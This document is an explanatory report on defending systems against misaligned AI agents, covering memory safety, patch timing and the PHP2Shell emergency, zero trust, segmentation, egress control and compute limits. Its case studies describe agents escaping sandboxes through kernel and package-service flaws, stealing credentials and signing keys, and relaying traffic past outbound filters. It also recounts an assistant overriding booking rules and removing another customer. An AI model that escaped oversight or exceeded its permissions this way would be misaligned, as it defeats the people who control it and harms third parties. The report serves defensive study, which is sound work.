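Memory safety would certainly have blocked one of the eleven steps, and perhaps three. The step it would certainly have blocked made little difference to the outcome, because the agents had already read credentials from a worker by another method and went on to run commands through an unrelated flaw.

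The Linux kernel flaw had more serious consequences because it gave the agents control of the underlying machine and let them move to other machines. It was plausibly a memory error, since the kernel is written mostly in C. OpenAI could also have fixed the flaw by installing the available patch, which would have been far quicker than rewriting the kernel.

Several of the flaws were in software written in memory-safe languages. The agents stole the signing key through a component that runs Ruby code on top of Java, and both languages prevent ordinary memory errors. The service failed because it trusted data from a package before checking it.

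Memory safety would have blocked even less in the other incidents. A perfect rewrite of the software in Rust would not have strengthened a weak password, prevented SQL injection or helped a maintainer recognize a deceptive proposal.

These cases probably understate the value of memory safety against a determined agent. The agents had easier routes, and an agent that found no exposed passwords or careless settings would have more reason to attack a browser or kernel. A memory error in the software that isolates untrusted code can also let an agent past restrictions that were otherwise correct, so this software and the programs that read files from strangers are good places to start replacing C and C++.

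Proofs could block some of the steps that memory safety cannot. The package service accepted a forged credential with an invalid signature and gave an agent administrator rights. A developer could specify that the service must never do this and try to prove that the code complies. The attempt would have exposed the flaw in June. Such a proof would not have helped with Hugging Face's shared connector account. The software correctly gave that account the rights that someone had assigned to it by mistake, and it could not detect that the agent was using a credential it had stolen.

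## Patching speed

Rewriting a large program in a memory-safe language can take years, while installing a fix for one known flaw may take minutes. But someone first has to find the flaw, write the fix and publish it, and many system owners then wait days or months before installing it. The kernel flaw that OpenAI's agents used on July 19 was already public and had a patch.

### How a fix can reveal a flaw

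A researcher who finds a flaw usually reports it privately to the software's maintainers. The maintainers write and test a fix, then publish it with a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalog. Owners of affected machines install the fix on their own schedules. An intruder can develop an exploit at any point in this sequence, but owners can't patch until the maintainers publish the fix.

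Publishing a fix also shows intruders where to look. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of an open-source program and see which lines changed. In the teacher's program from the previous section, the fix might be a line that rejects a fifth score, and anyone who reads it learns that every unpatched copy accepts one. A company that keeps its source code secret still has to ship the finished program, and intruders can compare versions of that too. The work is tedious for a person, but that would do little to stop an agent.

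### Counting exposed servers

Suppose 1,000 servers need a fix and the share still unpatched halves every 10 days. With a half-life of h days, the number unpatched after t days is

1,000 × 2^(−t/h)

The table's last column is the total number of days that servers remain unpatched, counting from day 1. A server patched on day 4 contributes three days.

| Half-life | Unpatched on day 1 | Unpatched on day 20 | Server-days of exposure after day 1 |
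|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 933 | 250 | about 13,500 |
| 5 days | 871 | 63 | about 6,300 |
| 1 day | 500 | fewer than 1 | about 720 |

If intruders need 20 days to build an exploit, cutting the half-life of unpatched servers from 10 days to five leaves three-quarters fewer servers exposed when the exploit is ready. If the exploit is ready on day 1, the same improvement leaves only 7% fewer exposed, and even a one-day half-life leaves half the servers exposed.

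The day 1 figures matter most against an agent that can attack every server within an hour. If the attack takes weeks to reach every server, the figures in the last column matter more, and there the five-day half-life still cuts exposure by more than half.

An intruder who needs only one of the 1,000 servers has much longer to find one unpatched. The expected number of unpatched servers drops below one after about ten half-lives, which is 100 days at the slowest rate in the table and 10 days at the fastest. In practice, the last few machines may take even longer because owners forget about some of them.

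A firm deadline deals with those late-patched servers better than a faster average patching time does. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) now recommends patching the riskiest flaws in as little as three days. If half of the remaining unpatched servers were patched every 10 days, 812 of the 1,000 servers would still be unpatched on day 3.

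### Measured times to exploitation

VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks on known flaws, found the first evidence of exploitation for 884 vulnerabilities in 2025. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that attackers exploited about 29% of them on or before the day the CVE was published, up from 23.6% in 2024. In the first half of 2026, the share fell to 23.4% of 495 flaws, but the median time from CVE publication to known exploitation also fell, from 120 days to 80.

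These figures suggest that faster patching makes the most difference for the roughly one-quarter of exploited flaws that intruders first used after the day of publication but before day 80. Nearly a quarter were already under attack by the day of publication, too early for most owners to have patched. Half were first exploited 80 days or more after publication, by which time even a 10-day half-life would leave only about four of 1,000 servers exposed.

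The dates are imprecise. Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine that the reality is more complex than the CVE date suggests (*Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, 2026). The first detected attack may also come well after the first actual attack.

VPNCentral's *One billion KEV records show patching teams are working harder* cites a measurement that looks more alarming. A Google report puts the mean time to exploitation at minus seven days, which means that attacks often begin before a patch exists. The mean can be negative even when the median is positive. For example, if intruders exploit one flaw 60 days before its patch, another nine days after and a third 30 days after, the mean is minus seven days and the median is plus nine.

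It is also unclear whether the volume of attacks is rising. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, found that confirmed exploitation of newly disclosed high-severity flaws roughly doubled in 2025, from 71 to 146. VulnCheck includes flaws of every severity, and its count of those exploited within 31 days of publication has barely changed: 196 for 2024, 194 for 2025 and about 200 for the first half of 2026. The number of new CVEs rose 45% in that half-year compared with the previous one, so a smaller share of them were exploited within 31 days.

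Patching does not seem to be keeping up. Tenable (2026), which supplied data for Verizon's annual report on data breaches, describes a widening gap between disclosing flaws and fixing them, and a significant increase in the number of flaws that organizations must patch because intruders are known to exploit them. According to VPNCentral's summary of a billion patching records from the security company Qualys, teams are also working harder but falling behind.

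### Agents and known flaws

Few studies measure how quickly an agent can turn a newly published fix into an exploit. ExploitGym comes fairly close because its tasks use real, known vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview exploited 17% of them with the main protections off. But ExploitGym supplies an input that triggers each flaw, whereas an intruder working from a published fix may have to produce that input first.

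*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* lists a best score of 12.5% on CVE-bench, a test that uses disclosed flaws in web applications. That figure is from February 2026 or earlier, and stronger models have appeared since.

Even at that rate, exploits could be cheap. If an attempt costs $20, a working exploit costs $160 on average. An intruder who uses it on the 250 servers still unpatched on day 20 has spent 64 cents per server. Like the earlier formula, this average assumes that attempts are independent.

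### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites. On October 21, 2026, its maintainers released fixes for two memory errors, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let someone run code on a server without logging in.

A developer had seen the first signs of one of these flaws in 2024, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Nobody knew how to exploit it at the time. Every proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to many third-party extensions. The security team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree, so work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls the delay a "structural failure."

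In August 2026, AI-assisted research showed how serious the problem was. The table draws on the foundation's account, reports that Tsai (2026) collected in *PHP2Shell*, and *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026). Times are UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 11 | The security firm Calif reports a working attack; OpenAI independently reports the same underlying flaw |
| October 16 | Chainguard, a software supplier, hears that something is coming in PHP and finds the flaw that night |
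| October 17 | An Amazon decoy server records an attempt to exploit it |
| October 20 | The CVE numbers leak, and PHP moves its release forward by a day |
| October 21, 02:00–08:00 | Amazon sees more attempts, apparently from several groups; Chainguard publishes fixed software at 07:41 |
| October 21, 14:00 | PHP's scheduled release of the fixes |
| October 24 | Another decoy server records a successful attack |
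| October 25 | The security company Dream finds traces of a campaign that took full control of 25 servers |

Chainguard says it used its own tools and a leading AI model, with a basic prompt to look for serious vulnerabilities in PHP. It had only a hint about which program to search and no fix to study. If such a hint is enough to find a vulnerability, announcing an upcoming emergency update lets intruders start searching before the fix appears.

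Maintainers use an embargo to get around this problem. They share the fix privately so that others can prepare, then everyone publishes together. One foundation board member said that close to 100 vendors were working to the PHP embargo. If hosts with 60% of the 1,000 servers in the earlier example patch at release, and the rest have a 10-day half-life, 373 servers are still exposed on day 1, fewer than with a one-day half-life and no embargo.

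Someone else may find the flaw before a fix is available. PHP's fix appeared 71 days after Calif's report. If other searchers had a 10% chance of finding the flaw each week, they would have a 65% chance of finding it within ten weeks. In fact, OpenAI found it on the first day, and the security company Wiz reported it on August 24. Nobody has established how the October 17 intruder learned of it.

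Chainguard's chief executive says he released the fix early partly because other companies had confirmed attacks. The foundation's board member says those companies had reported only probing and failed attempts. Amazon says it is unclear whether any of the attempts it recorded before the release would have worked on a real system. Barnes considers the early release a mistake, and the fact that fixes reveal flaws supports his view. Chainguard's builds protected anyone who installed them, but they also let intruders study the fix for six hours while other distributors were still packaging it.

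### Why the damage was limited

Attempts began four days before the fix, which by the half-life calculation should have led to disaster. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) adds that mass activity followed soon after the release and that many servers run outdated versions of PHP. Yet GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) reports about 209,000 attempts by October 28 and only two confirmed successes, based on data from a network of decoy machines.

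Both successes came from a single address, and each took under 20 seconds. Most of the other attackers probably didn't have a working exploit, so those numbers don't mean that each attempt had a one in 100,000 chance of succeeding.

The flaw was also harder to exploit on a busy server than on a quiet one. According to one explanation Tsai links to, an attack has to reach the same slot on the server repeatedly, and on a live website other visitors' requests keep changing the order. This difficulty gave owners time to patch, although an agent might overcome it with enough attempts.

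Some organizations gained time by taking websites offline. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that companies and governments did this to hundreds of sites on October 21. The hosting company DreamHost soon had the fixes on its entire network. In December, Irei asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the industry had overreacted. The small number of known break-ins isn't enough to tell, because the precautions removed many of the targets.

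Some attacks succeeded. Dream describes the campaign it found as apparently Chinese and AI-assisted, and says the victims included systems in a US government-affiliated environment. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) counts 24 compromised firewalls and places the targets in four countries. In *PHP had a rough week for security*, Whittaker (2026) credits the embargo with preventing worse but also says defenders were lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit.

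### Ways to shorten the delay

A browser maker can send an update straight to its users, but a PHP fix often passes through a Linux distributor or a hosting company first. Volker Dusch, who worked on the fixes, discusses this delay in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026). Operators spent October 21 working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new package and how to tell that it had installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). With an up-to-date list of what software ran on which machines, they would already have known whether they ran PHP.

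Automatic updates install fixes without waiting for a person to act, but they also spread a faulty or malicious update before anyone notices. Fifteen systems installed Mythos 5's malicious package in the hour before PyPI removed it. Waiting a day before installing anything new would have kept the package out, but it would also have delayed the PHP fix just as mass attacks began. A company could delay only routine releases and install security fixes at once, although an intruder who controls a maintainer's account could label anything a security fix.

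Until they have a patch, owners can sometimes block access to a flaw by turning off the feature that leads to it or filtering the requests that reach it. Two such measures for PHP circulated before the release. A core PHP developer, asked whether one of them might be enough, replied that patching was the only mitigation. OpenAI had reported in September that there were other ways to reach the same flaw, so a filter that blocked one could leave others open. Taking a server offline blocks every remote route to it but also stops the service it provides.

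AI could also write the fixes. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* reports best scores of 78.8% on a set of ordinary software bugs and 22.3% on a set of security flaws, again with models that are now out of date. But the PHP team's main difficulty in 2024 was choosing between fixes. Even if a model had quickly written every candidate, the team would still have had to decide which users' programs to break. Better automated testing might have helped more, by showing how many extensions each candidate affected.

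A hurried fix can be incomplete. On November 19, PHP patched seven more critical flaws, including a gap in the October fix (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Another flaw became public two days after the October release, but its fix was also not due until November 19 (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). Even owners who patched promptly had no official patch to install for those 27 days.

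A few people do much of this work. In *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (2026), Daubois says the team published 15 CVEs between July 1 and mid-October and closed 106 other reports, about seven for every CVE, as invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. A backlog remained. AI has made reports easy to write, but a false one can take as long to rule out as a real one takes to confirm. The team uses AI to group and check reports, while a person decides each case and writes or reviews every patch. PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026) mentions that a developer pushed the October fixes at 6:30 in the morning after four hours of sleep.

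### Whether AI discovery favors defenders or attackers

AI models now find flaws faster than people did, and security researchers disagree about whether this helps attackers or defenders more. Those who think defenders gain more argue that a maintainer can fix a flaw once for everyone, and attackers then can't use it against anyone who installs the fix. Garrity thinks that, for now, giving defenders access to advanced models is more likely to help them than to help attackers. By mid-2026, intruders had exploited 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 flaws that researchers found with AI help, about the same share as for flaws in general.

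This evidence is weaker than it looks. It covers only disclosed flaws, so it leaves out any that attackers found with AI and kept secret. Many of the disclosures were also recent, and exploitation often comes much later. The data end in June, before the PHP emergency.

The argument that attackers have the advantage depends on poorly maintained software. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* argues that human attackers used to ignore small or obscure programs because a custom exploit cost too much, and that agents make them worth attacking. A flaw can't be fixed once for everyone if no one is left to write the patch. Even when software is well maintained, an attacker needs only one machine whose owner hasn't installed the patch.

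Much depends on whether attackers and maintainers find the same flaws. If an attacker's model can find 20 flaws in a program and the maintainers, using a similar model, have found and fixed 18 of them, the attacker still has two and may need only one. The repeated discoveries of the PHP flaw suggest considerable overlap, at least for serious flaws in heavily studied code. But the PHP Foundation had also had the code scanned with Claude Mythos earlier in the year, and it says the full danger became clear only with the later reports. Maintainers therefore have to search again whenever a stronger model appears.

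Finding flaws helps defenders only if they can fix them. Garrity notes that Anthropic claimed 23,019 findings from its project to secure widely used software, but he could trace only 126 to published CVEs. He takes this as a sign of hype, and some of the findings may be false or trivial. But if many are real, the low number of CVEs suggests that many flaws remain unfixed, and an attacker's model could find them too.

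The defenders' case seems stronger for popular software with quick updates and enough maintainers. Attackers are better placed against neglected software and machines that owners rarely update. Even before the wider dispute is settled, a company worried about its own agents can list every program those agents can reach and replace the ones that no longer receive fixes.

### Flaws without a fix

Fast patching doesn't protect against a zero-day, because there is no patch to install yet. In July, OpenAI's agents used zero-days in Artifactory, a package service, to get out of their test environment. Artifactory's maker later published fixes, and its release notes credit OpenAI staff with eight CVEs (Willison, 2026, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*).

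Willison concludes from the incident that the best models, without extra safeguards, will find an exploit if one exists. This is a reasonable assumption when deciding how much to depend on a single program, such as a package service, though it is hard to test because a failed search may mean only that there was no exploit to find.

A patch also doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. Someone who broke into a PHP server on October 20 could have left a second way in, and installing the new version the next day would not have closed it. Sperisen and colleagues infer that partly patched systems are easier for the next agent, which applies here too. Owners of servers that were exposed before the fix need to look for signs of a break-in and rebuild any machine they can't confirm is clean.

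The attackers in Dream's report took full control of the server by combining the PHP flaw with a second exploit against the operating system's kernel. If a fix for the kernel flaw already existed, installing it could have limited them to the PHP process's permissions, even while PHP had no patch.

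## Zero trust, least privilege and outbound traffic control

An intruder who takes over one program can do whatever that program is allowed to do, and can use its machine to reach others. Organizations have traditionally put their strongest checks at the edge of the network and trusted anyone who passed them, which makes it easier for an intruder to spread once inside. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this lateral movement one of the biggest challenges for US federal agencies. It also gives a widely used definition of zero trust, in which an organization assumes that an attacker is already on the network and therefore checks every request.

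### Following one request

Suppose an accountant wants to open a payroll file. Software that controls access to the file, called a policy enforcement point, holds the request while a policy decision point checks it against the organization's rules. The check amounts to five questions, which apply to software as well as people.

| Question | Accountant | AI agent that checks invoices |
|---|---|---|
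| Who is asking? | An employee with a password and a second proof of identity | An agent with its own key, working for a named employee |
| From which device? | A company laptop with current patches | A registered virtual machine |
| For what? | To read the payroll file | To read this month's invoices |
| Under which rule? | Payroll staff may read the file | Invoice agents may read invoices but not change or pay them |
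| For how long? | One session | 15 minutes |

If every answer is acceptable, the enforcement point opens a connection only to that file. Opening the tax records requires a new decision. The system can refuse an unpatched laptop even when the accountant's password is correct.

Rose and colleagues compare older network security with an airport where passengers go through a checkpoint once and then mix freely in the terminal. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to each gate, which shrinks the area where everyone trusts everyone else.

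The definition allows a check made "sometime recently," so an agent that takes over the accountant's laptop mid-session can use the open connection until the session ends or the system checks again. The principles also don't cover services for the general public. This limits their value at a company like Hugging Face, whose servers process datasets that its users upload.

### Smaller permissions and shorter-lived credentials

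Least privilege means giving each person or program only the permissions its work requires. If a misaligned agent had permission only to read a table of invoices, it could still leak them, but it would need another identity to make a payment.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. A one-hour credential stolen at a random moment remains valid for another 30 minutes on average. Agents can act within that time. In July, by OpenAI's timeline, agents posted a Hugging Face worker's credentials for others to use 26 minutes after the worker disclosed them. A 15-minute credential would have expired before the others saw it, but the agent that stole it could have used it immediately. An agent that still controls the machine can often request a new credential when the old one expires.

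Hardware-bound credentials keep the secret key inside a chip, which answers a fresh challenge at each login without releasing the key. An agent that copies every file on the machine therefore can't use the credential on another machine. But an agent that controls the original machine can still log in from there by having the chip answer the challenges.

Many credentials have neither protection. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts about 28.6 million new passwords, keys and tokens in public code on GitHub during 2025, 34% more than the year before. Of the working credentials the company found there in 2022, 64% still worked four years later. The company says teams leave old credentials in place because replacing them can break working systems. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked credentials, so it benefits if the problem looks large, but even a much lower figure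 would leave agents plenty to find. A credential with a one-hour life would almost always have expired before anyone came across it.

### What one stolen credential reaches

Network segmentation divides a network into zones and blocks most connections between them. For example, a company might have 30 machines, six each in sales, finance, engineering, web services and backups. An AI agent takes over one machine in sales and steals its user's login. For simplicity, this example assumes the login works on every machine the agent can connect to.

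Suppose an agent is on one of the six sales machines at a company with 30 machines. On a flat network, where every machine can connect to every other, the agent can reach all 29 others. If the company puts each department in its own segment, the agent can reach only the other five in sales.

The company then adds a maintenance gateway that can connect to every machine to install updates. A single service account, which is used by software rather than a person, can log in to every machine through the gateway. Its password is in a file on each machine. The agent reads the file on a machine in sales, logs in to the gateway and can reach all 29 machines again.

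| Network | Permitted connections | Other machines within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 870 | 29 |
| Five segments | 150 | 5 |
| Five segments, one service account for all of them | 210 | 29 |
| Five segments, a separate service account for each | 210 | 5 |

The second column counts each direction separately. On the flat network, each of the 30 machines can connect to 29 others, which makes 870 connections. The gateway adds 60, one in each direction for each machine. An auditor who counted only connections would report that the company had removed 76% of them, although the stolen login still reaches as many machines as at the start. The last two networks have the same connections and differ only in what the service accounts may do.

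Where the company stores the password also matters. If the shared account's password is on just one backup machine, an agent that starts on a random machine has a one in five chance of starting in that segment. Its average reach is then

(1/5 × 29) + (4/5 × 5) = 9.8 machines

This is much better than 29, but an agent that starts in the backup segment still reaches everything. Separate accounts prevent that, provided the gateway has no flaw.

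Hugging Face's shared connector was a larger version of this account, and its credential gave the agents a list of about 54 destinations. Real machines also tend to hold more than one useful credential. GitGuardian studied machines compromised in an earlier software supply chain attack and found more than ten credentials on 44% of them. Most of those machines were automated build systems, which often need access to many other services.

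### Refusals and excessive permissions

If the invoice agent has no permission to make payments, its payment requests will fail no matter how often it tries or how skilled it is, unless it finds a flaw in the software that checks permissions or obtains another identity. A missing permission is therefore one of the few ordinary defenses that can block an agent rather than only slow it down.

In July, OpenAI's agents got the company's package service to issue them credentials that lasted a year and were not tied to any account. They later tried to use this access to gain administrator rights, but failed. Four days afterward, they stole the service's signing key and no longer needed those credentials.

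An agent that meets a refusal can look for a permission that someone granted by mistake. Suppose a company has 500 accounts and each has a 1% chance of carrying one dangerous permission too many. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99^500 = 99.3%

The arithmetic is the same as for repeated attempts, with the number of accounts in place of the number of tries. To bring the chance down to 5%, the company would need an error rate of about one in 10,000. Deleting accounts may be easier. With 50 accounts and the original error rate, the chance is about 40%.

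A person who tests one account a minute needs more than eight hours to check all 500, while an agent that tests ten a second needs less than a minute. A company therefore has to find the bad setting before an agent does. OpenAI is building tools that use its own models to regularly test whether its security rules still hold, since ordinary changes to a system can reopen a closed gap.

### Agents that already have access

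A company's own agents pass identity checks because the company gave them an identity. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments under the agent's name. These actions look legitimate in the logs, which delays detection. A misaligned agent with the same access could do the same things without an attacker.

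Security engineers call it a confused deputy problem when someone with few permissions gets a more powerful program to act for them. One remedy is to allow an action only if both the agent and the person it works for have permission to take it. If the agent may approve payments of up to $10,000 but the clerk who asked may approve only $500, the limit should be $500. The system has to confirm the clerk's authority through the clerk's own login, because a misaligned agent could falsely claim that the request came from a manager.

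A notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes a real but much smaller case that ABC News reported in August. An AI assistant booking gym classes for a user changed the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal. The notice treats this as an example of an agent finding an unintended shortcut. The system also seems to have lacked a permission check, since a customer's login should not be able to remove someone else from a list. With that check in place, the outcome would have depended less on the assistant's judgment.

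Coding assistants can pick up extra credentials especially easily because they can read the internal code they work on. GitGuardian found at least one password, key or token in 32.2% of companies' internal code repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. Developers may be less careful in internal repositories because outsiders can't see them.

Least privilege helps less when the job itself requires a dangerous permission. An agent that installs software updates must be able to change other machines, so it could install something harmful. The company can limit the agent to packages that a separate system has approved, or require a second approval for sensitive machines. Both slow down the work, and the second approval depends on the reviewer noticing a problem.

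### Routes around a blocked connection

The strictest form of outbound traffic control blocks all traffic except to destinations on an approved list. This can keep an intruder from sending out stolen data, fetching tools or attacking another company. But an approved destination may be able to forward traffic to one that isn't on the list.

OpenAI's agents showed this in May, about six weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face. Some had limited web access through a cache, a service that fetches pages on behalf of research programs. OpenAI reports that the agents found other people's publicly accessible Hugging Face credentials and used them to set up a small relay application there. Five minutes later, one agent was using the relay to send a Google search. The agents then built a second relay through the first.

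Shared internal services create the same problem, as OpenAI's package service did in July. A defender can find such routes with the same kind of count as in the 30-machine example, by listing every service the agent can contact, then everything those services can contact, and so on until the list stops growing. If the internet is on the list, the agent has a possible route out, although it may need to exploit a flaw to use it.

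Blocking web traffic alone does not take an environment offline, and other outbound routes are easy to overlook. Check Point, a security company, found one in the environment where ChatGPT runs code, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center. The environment blocked ordinary web traffic but still allowed lookups in the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Check Point showed that these lookups could carry data out and commands back in. OpenAI fixed the problem in February 2026, and there was no sign that anyone had abused it.

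The most reliable fix is to remove the service's own internet access. A company can download approved packages in advance and copy them to a server with no outside connection, so an agent that takes over the server still can't reach the internet through it. This is less convenient, because a researcher who needs a new package has to wait for someone to add it. Giving each test its own copy of the server would also make it harder for agents to leave messages for one another, but the company would have more machines to maintain.

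### Virtual machines and independent network rules

Many companies run untrusted code in containers. All the containers on a machine share its operating-system kernel, so a kernel flaw can let an agent escape its container and get into everything else on the machine. This happened at OpenAI on July 19. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so the same exploit would have given the agents control of only that virtual machine. They would have needed a second flaw, in the software that separates virtual machines, to go further.

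Virtual machines can have security flaws, so network rules should not depend on the virtual machine remaining secure. On July 9, OpenAI's outbound rules held even though an agent controlled the virtual machine around its sandbox, because the company enforced the rules outside that machine. OpenAI has since extended this approach by putting separate controls around the sandbox and the cluster.

A defender can judge whether a network rule is independent by asking whether someone with full control of the sandbox could change it, which depends partly on credentials. On July 19 the agents used stolen cloud credentials to create load balancers, devices that distribute incoming traffic, which may have exposed some of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet. The credentials let the agents create a new way in without defeating a firewall, so permission to change the network deserves at least as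 much protection as the data behind it. OpenAI now aims to prevent workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries.

OpenAI also says it is isolating, restricting or replacing the services its sandboxes can still reach, so that none can be used to bypass these controls.

### Identities for AI agents

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise developers to give every agent its own identity and cryptographic keys, and to keep a registry of approved agents. Other systems should refuse any agent or key that isn't in the registry. They should also check permission each time an agent acts, because a decision made when the agent started may be out of date. An agent should not be able to raise its own privileges, and any authority it passes to another agent should expire. The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

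Separate identities are most useful after something goes wrong, because defenders can see what a single agent did and cut off only that agent. If a hundred agents share one credential, defenders can't tell from the credential which agent misbehaved, and revoking it stops all hundred. But checking an agent against a registry only confirms which agent is making the request. A misaligned agent on the approved list will pass that check every time, so its permissions have to limit what it can do.

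Setting those permissions is harder for an agent than for an ordinary program, which does the same few things every day. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, ask how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. An agent that repairs software faults may need to read a log file on Monday and restart a database on Tuesday. Its owner can grant both permissions in advance, which gives it more access than it needs on either day, or have a person approve each new request, which is slow and may lead that person to approve requests out of habit. The joint guidance suggests dividing the work among agents with separate roles, such as reading and acting. An agent that only reads can have fairly broad access without being able to change anything, although it may still come across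 credentials.

In a NIST draft that sets out questions for a future project, Booth and colleagues also ask whether an agent's identity should be tied to particular hardware, and how to link its actions to the person who authorized them. The draft covers agents inside a company and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later, so it does not yet deal with agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The NCCoE's project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, has a summary of the comments and a request for more, but no finished guide, so companies are deploying agents before the standards for identifying them exist.

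### How widely organizations use these measures

In surveys, far more organizations want zero trust than have it. Gartner (2024), a research company, reported that 63% of organizations worldwide had fully or partly adopted a zero trust strategy, but that the strategy typically covered half or less of their systems. In Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 Zero Trust Report* (2026), 82% of respondents said zero trust network access for all users and devices was essential, but 17% had fully put it in place.

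Adoption of segmentation also lags. Cisco's *The Segmentation Report 2026* (2026) cites the company's survey from the previous year, in which 79% of security professionals called segmentation a top priority. Only 33% had fully implemented both its broad form, which separates large zones, and microsegmentation, which puts boundaries around individual systems or small groups of them. Elisity, which sells microsegmentation, published a survey by the research firm Omdia of 352 security decision-makers in healthcare and manufacturing. In that survey, 76% had deployed multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, but only 24% had deployed microsegmentation for critical systems. According to Elisity's summary, 9% said that it protected more than 80% of those systems. Omdia's results may not hold for other industries.

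Companies that sell these products paid for most of the surveys and benefit from showing a gap. Respondents have the opposite incentive, to make their own security sound better than it is. The percentages measure different things, so they can't show whether adoption is rising. But they all suggest that an agent inside a typical organization will find large areas with few internal barriers.

Small companies are probably worse off. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) notes that many of them may keep all their computers on one network or just a few, so an intruder with a working credential can reach most systems. It suggests that an isolated backup server may keep the intruder from reaching everything. A company that can't afford to divide its whole network could start by isolating its backup server.

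### Which components have evidence behind them

Critics can fairly object that "zero trust" has become a sales label for products that vary widely in value. Rose and colleagues describe it as a set of principles and warn that an organization can't achieve it just by replacing its technology. They also say that attackers' response to zero trust needs more research. The label may not last. In *What is Beyond Zero?*, Afifi-Sabet (2026) reports that some experts want something more robust for the AI era and that Google is backing a successor called Beyond Zero. Buyers therefore learn more from evidence about each component than from the label.

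The best direct evidence from AI agents is about refused permissions and blocked connections. In the July incident, both stopped the agents' direct attempts, and the agents got further only by finding another credential or route. A single incident can't show how often this happens, but the way these controls work gives good reason to expect the same result elsewhere.

Reducing the number of exposed systems has the best support from wider research. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2023) reviewed studies of how well security measures work, because no authority collects this evidence and ranks the measures. Attack surface management, which means finding and reducing the systems an attacker can reach, consistently came first, and regular patching came second. These studies predate today's agents, but an agent can't reach an unexposed service any more than a person can.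 Organizations that manage their exposure well may also be better run in other ways, which could make the measure look more effective than it is.

The case for segmentation rests more on reasoning than on experiments. The 30-machine example shows what segmentation can do when the rules are right, but nobody has tested the same agents on a network with and without it. GPT-6.2 Astra reached the separate research systems every time on AISI's hardened range, but because of the router error and the lack of defenders, that result is better evidence of how dangerous small mistakes are than of how well correct segmentation works.

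Evidence on short-lived credentials is indirect. GitGuardian's figures show how long stolen credentials can remain useful. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, an automated defender that failed to replace stolen credentials lost as many machines as were lost with no defender. Neither source compares credentials with different lifetimes.

Multi-factor authentication is the most widely deployed component in the Omdia survey, and it remains a good defense against stolen passwords. But it usually protects people's accounts, because a service account can't approve a prompt on a phone. The agents in July relied mostly on credentials that belonged to software. Hardware-bound keys and narrow permissions can protect service accounts.

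Products that score how unusual a request looks are the hardest to judge, because a general-purpose agent may do something new every day as part of its job. An ordinary program has a narrow routine, so departures from it stand out. A company considering such a product can ask what happens when an agent with a valid credential requests something it doesn't need. If the system refuses because the agent lacks permission, retrying won't help. If the system only raises a risk score, the agent may get through by behaving more normally, unless someone responds to the score in time.

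## Compute access controls

An AI agent can act only while a machine somewhere is running its model, unlike a human intruder, who can lose access to one machine, think the problem over and try again from another. Whoever controls the machine running the model can therefore end an intrusion without first finding every account and file the agent has touched. How much this helps depends on where the model runs.

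| Where the model runs | Who can switch it off | Ordinary controls |
|---|---|---|
| On its developer's servers | The developer | Job permissions, quotas, usage alerts |
| Elsewhere, from a copy of its weights | The owner of the new machine, if they notice | Restricted weight storage and transfer limits before the copy leaves; customer and payment checks afterward |
| Elsewhere, using a model that anyone can download | The owner of the machine, if they notice | Customer and payment checks |

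*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), a study of self-replication, notes that an agent built on a closed model needs to copy only its own software and settings, because the copy can still reach the model through the provider's online service. Such copies start quickly, but the provider can disable them by cutting off their access. An agent built on an openly downloadable model has to copy or download all the weights, which takes longer, but the copy then doesn't depend on a model provider.

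### Quotas and spending limits

On a developer's cluster, a program called a scheduler assigns jobs to processors. Job permissions determine which accounts may start a job, and quotas cap how many processors each account may use. If an agent's account has a quota of eight processors, the scheduler will not assign it a ninth, however often the agent requests one.

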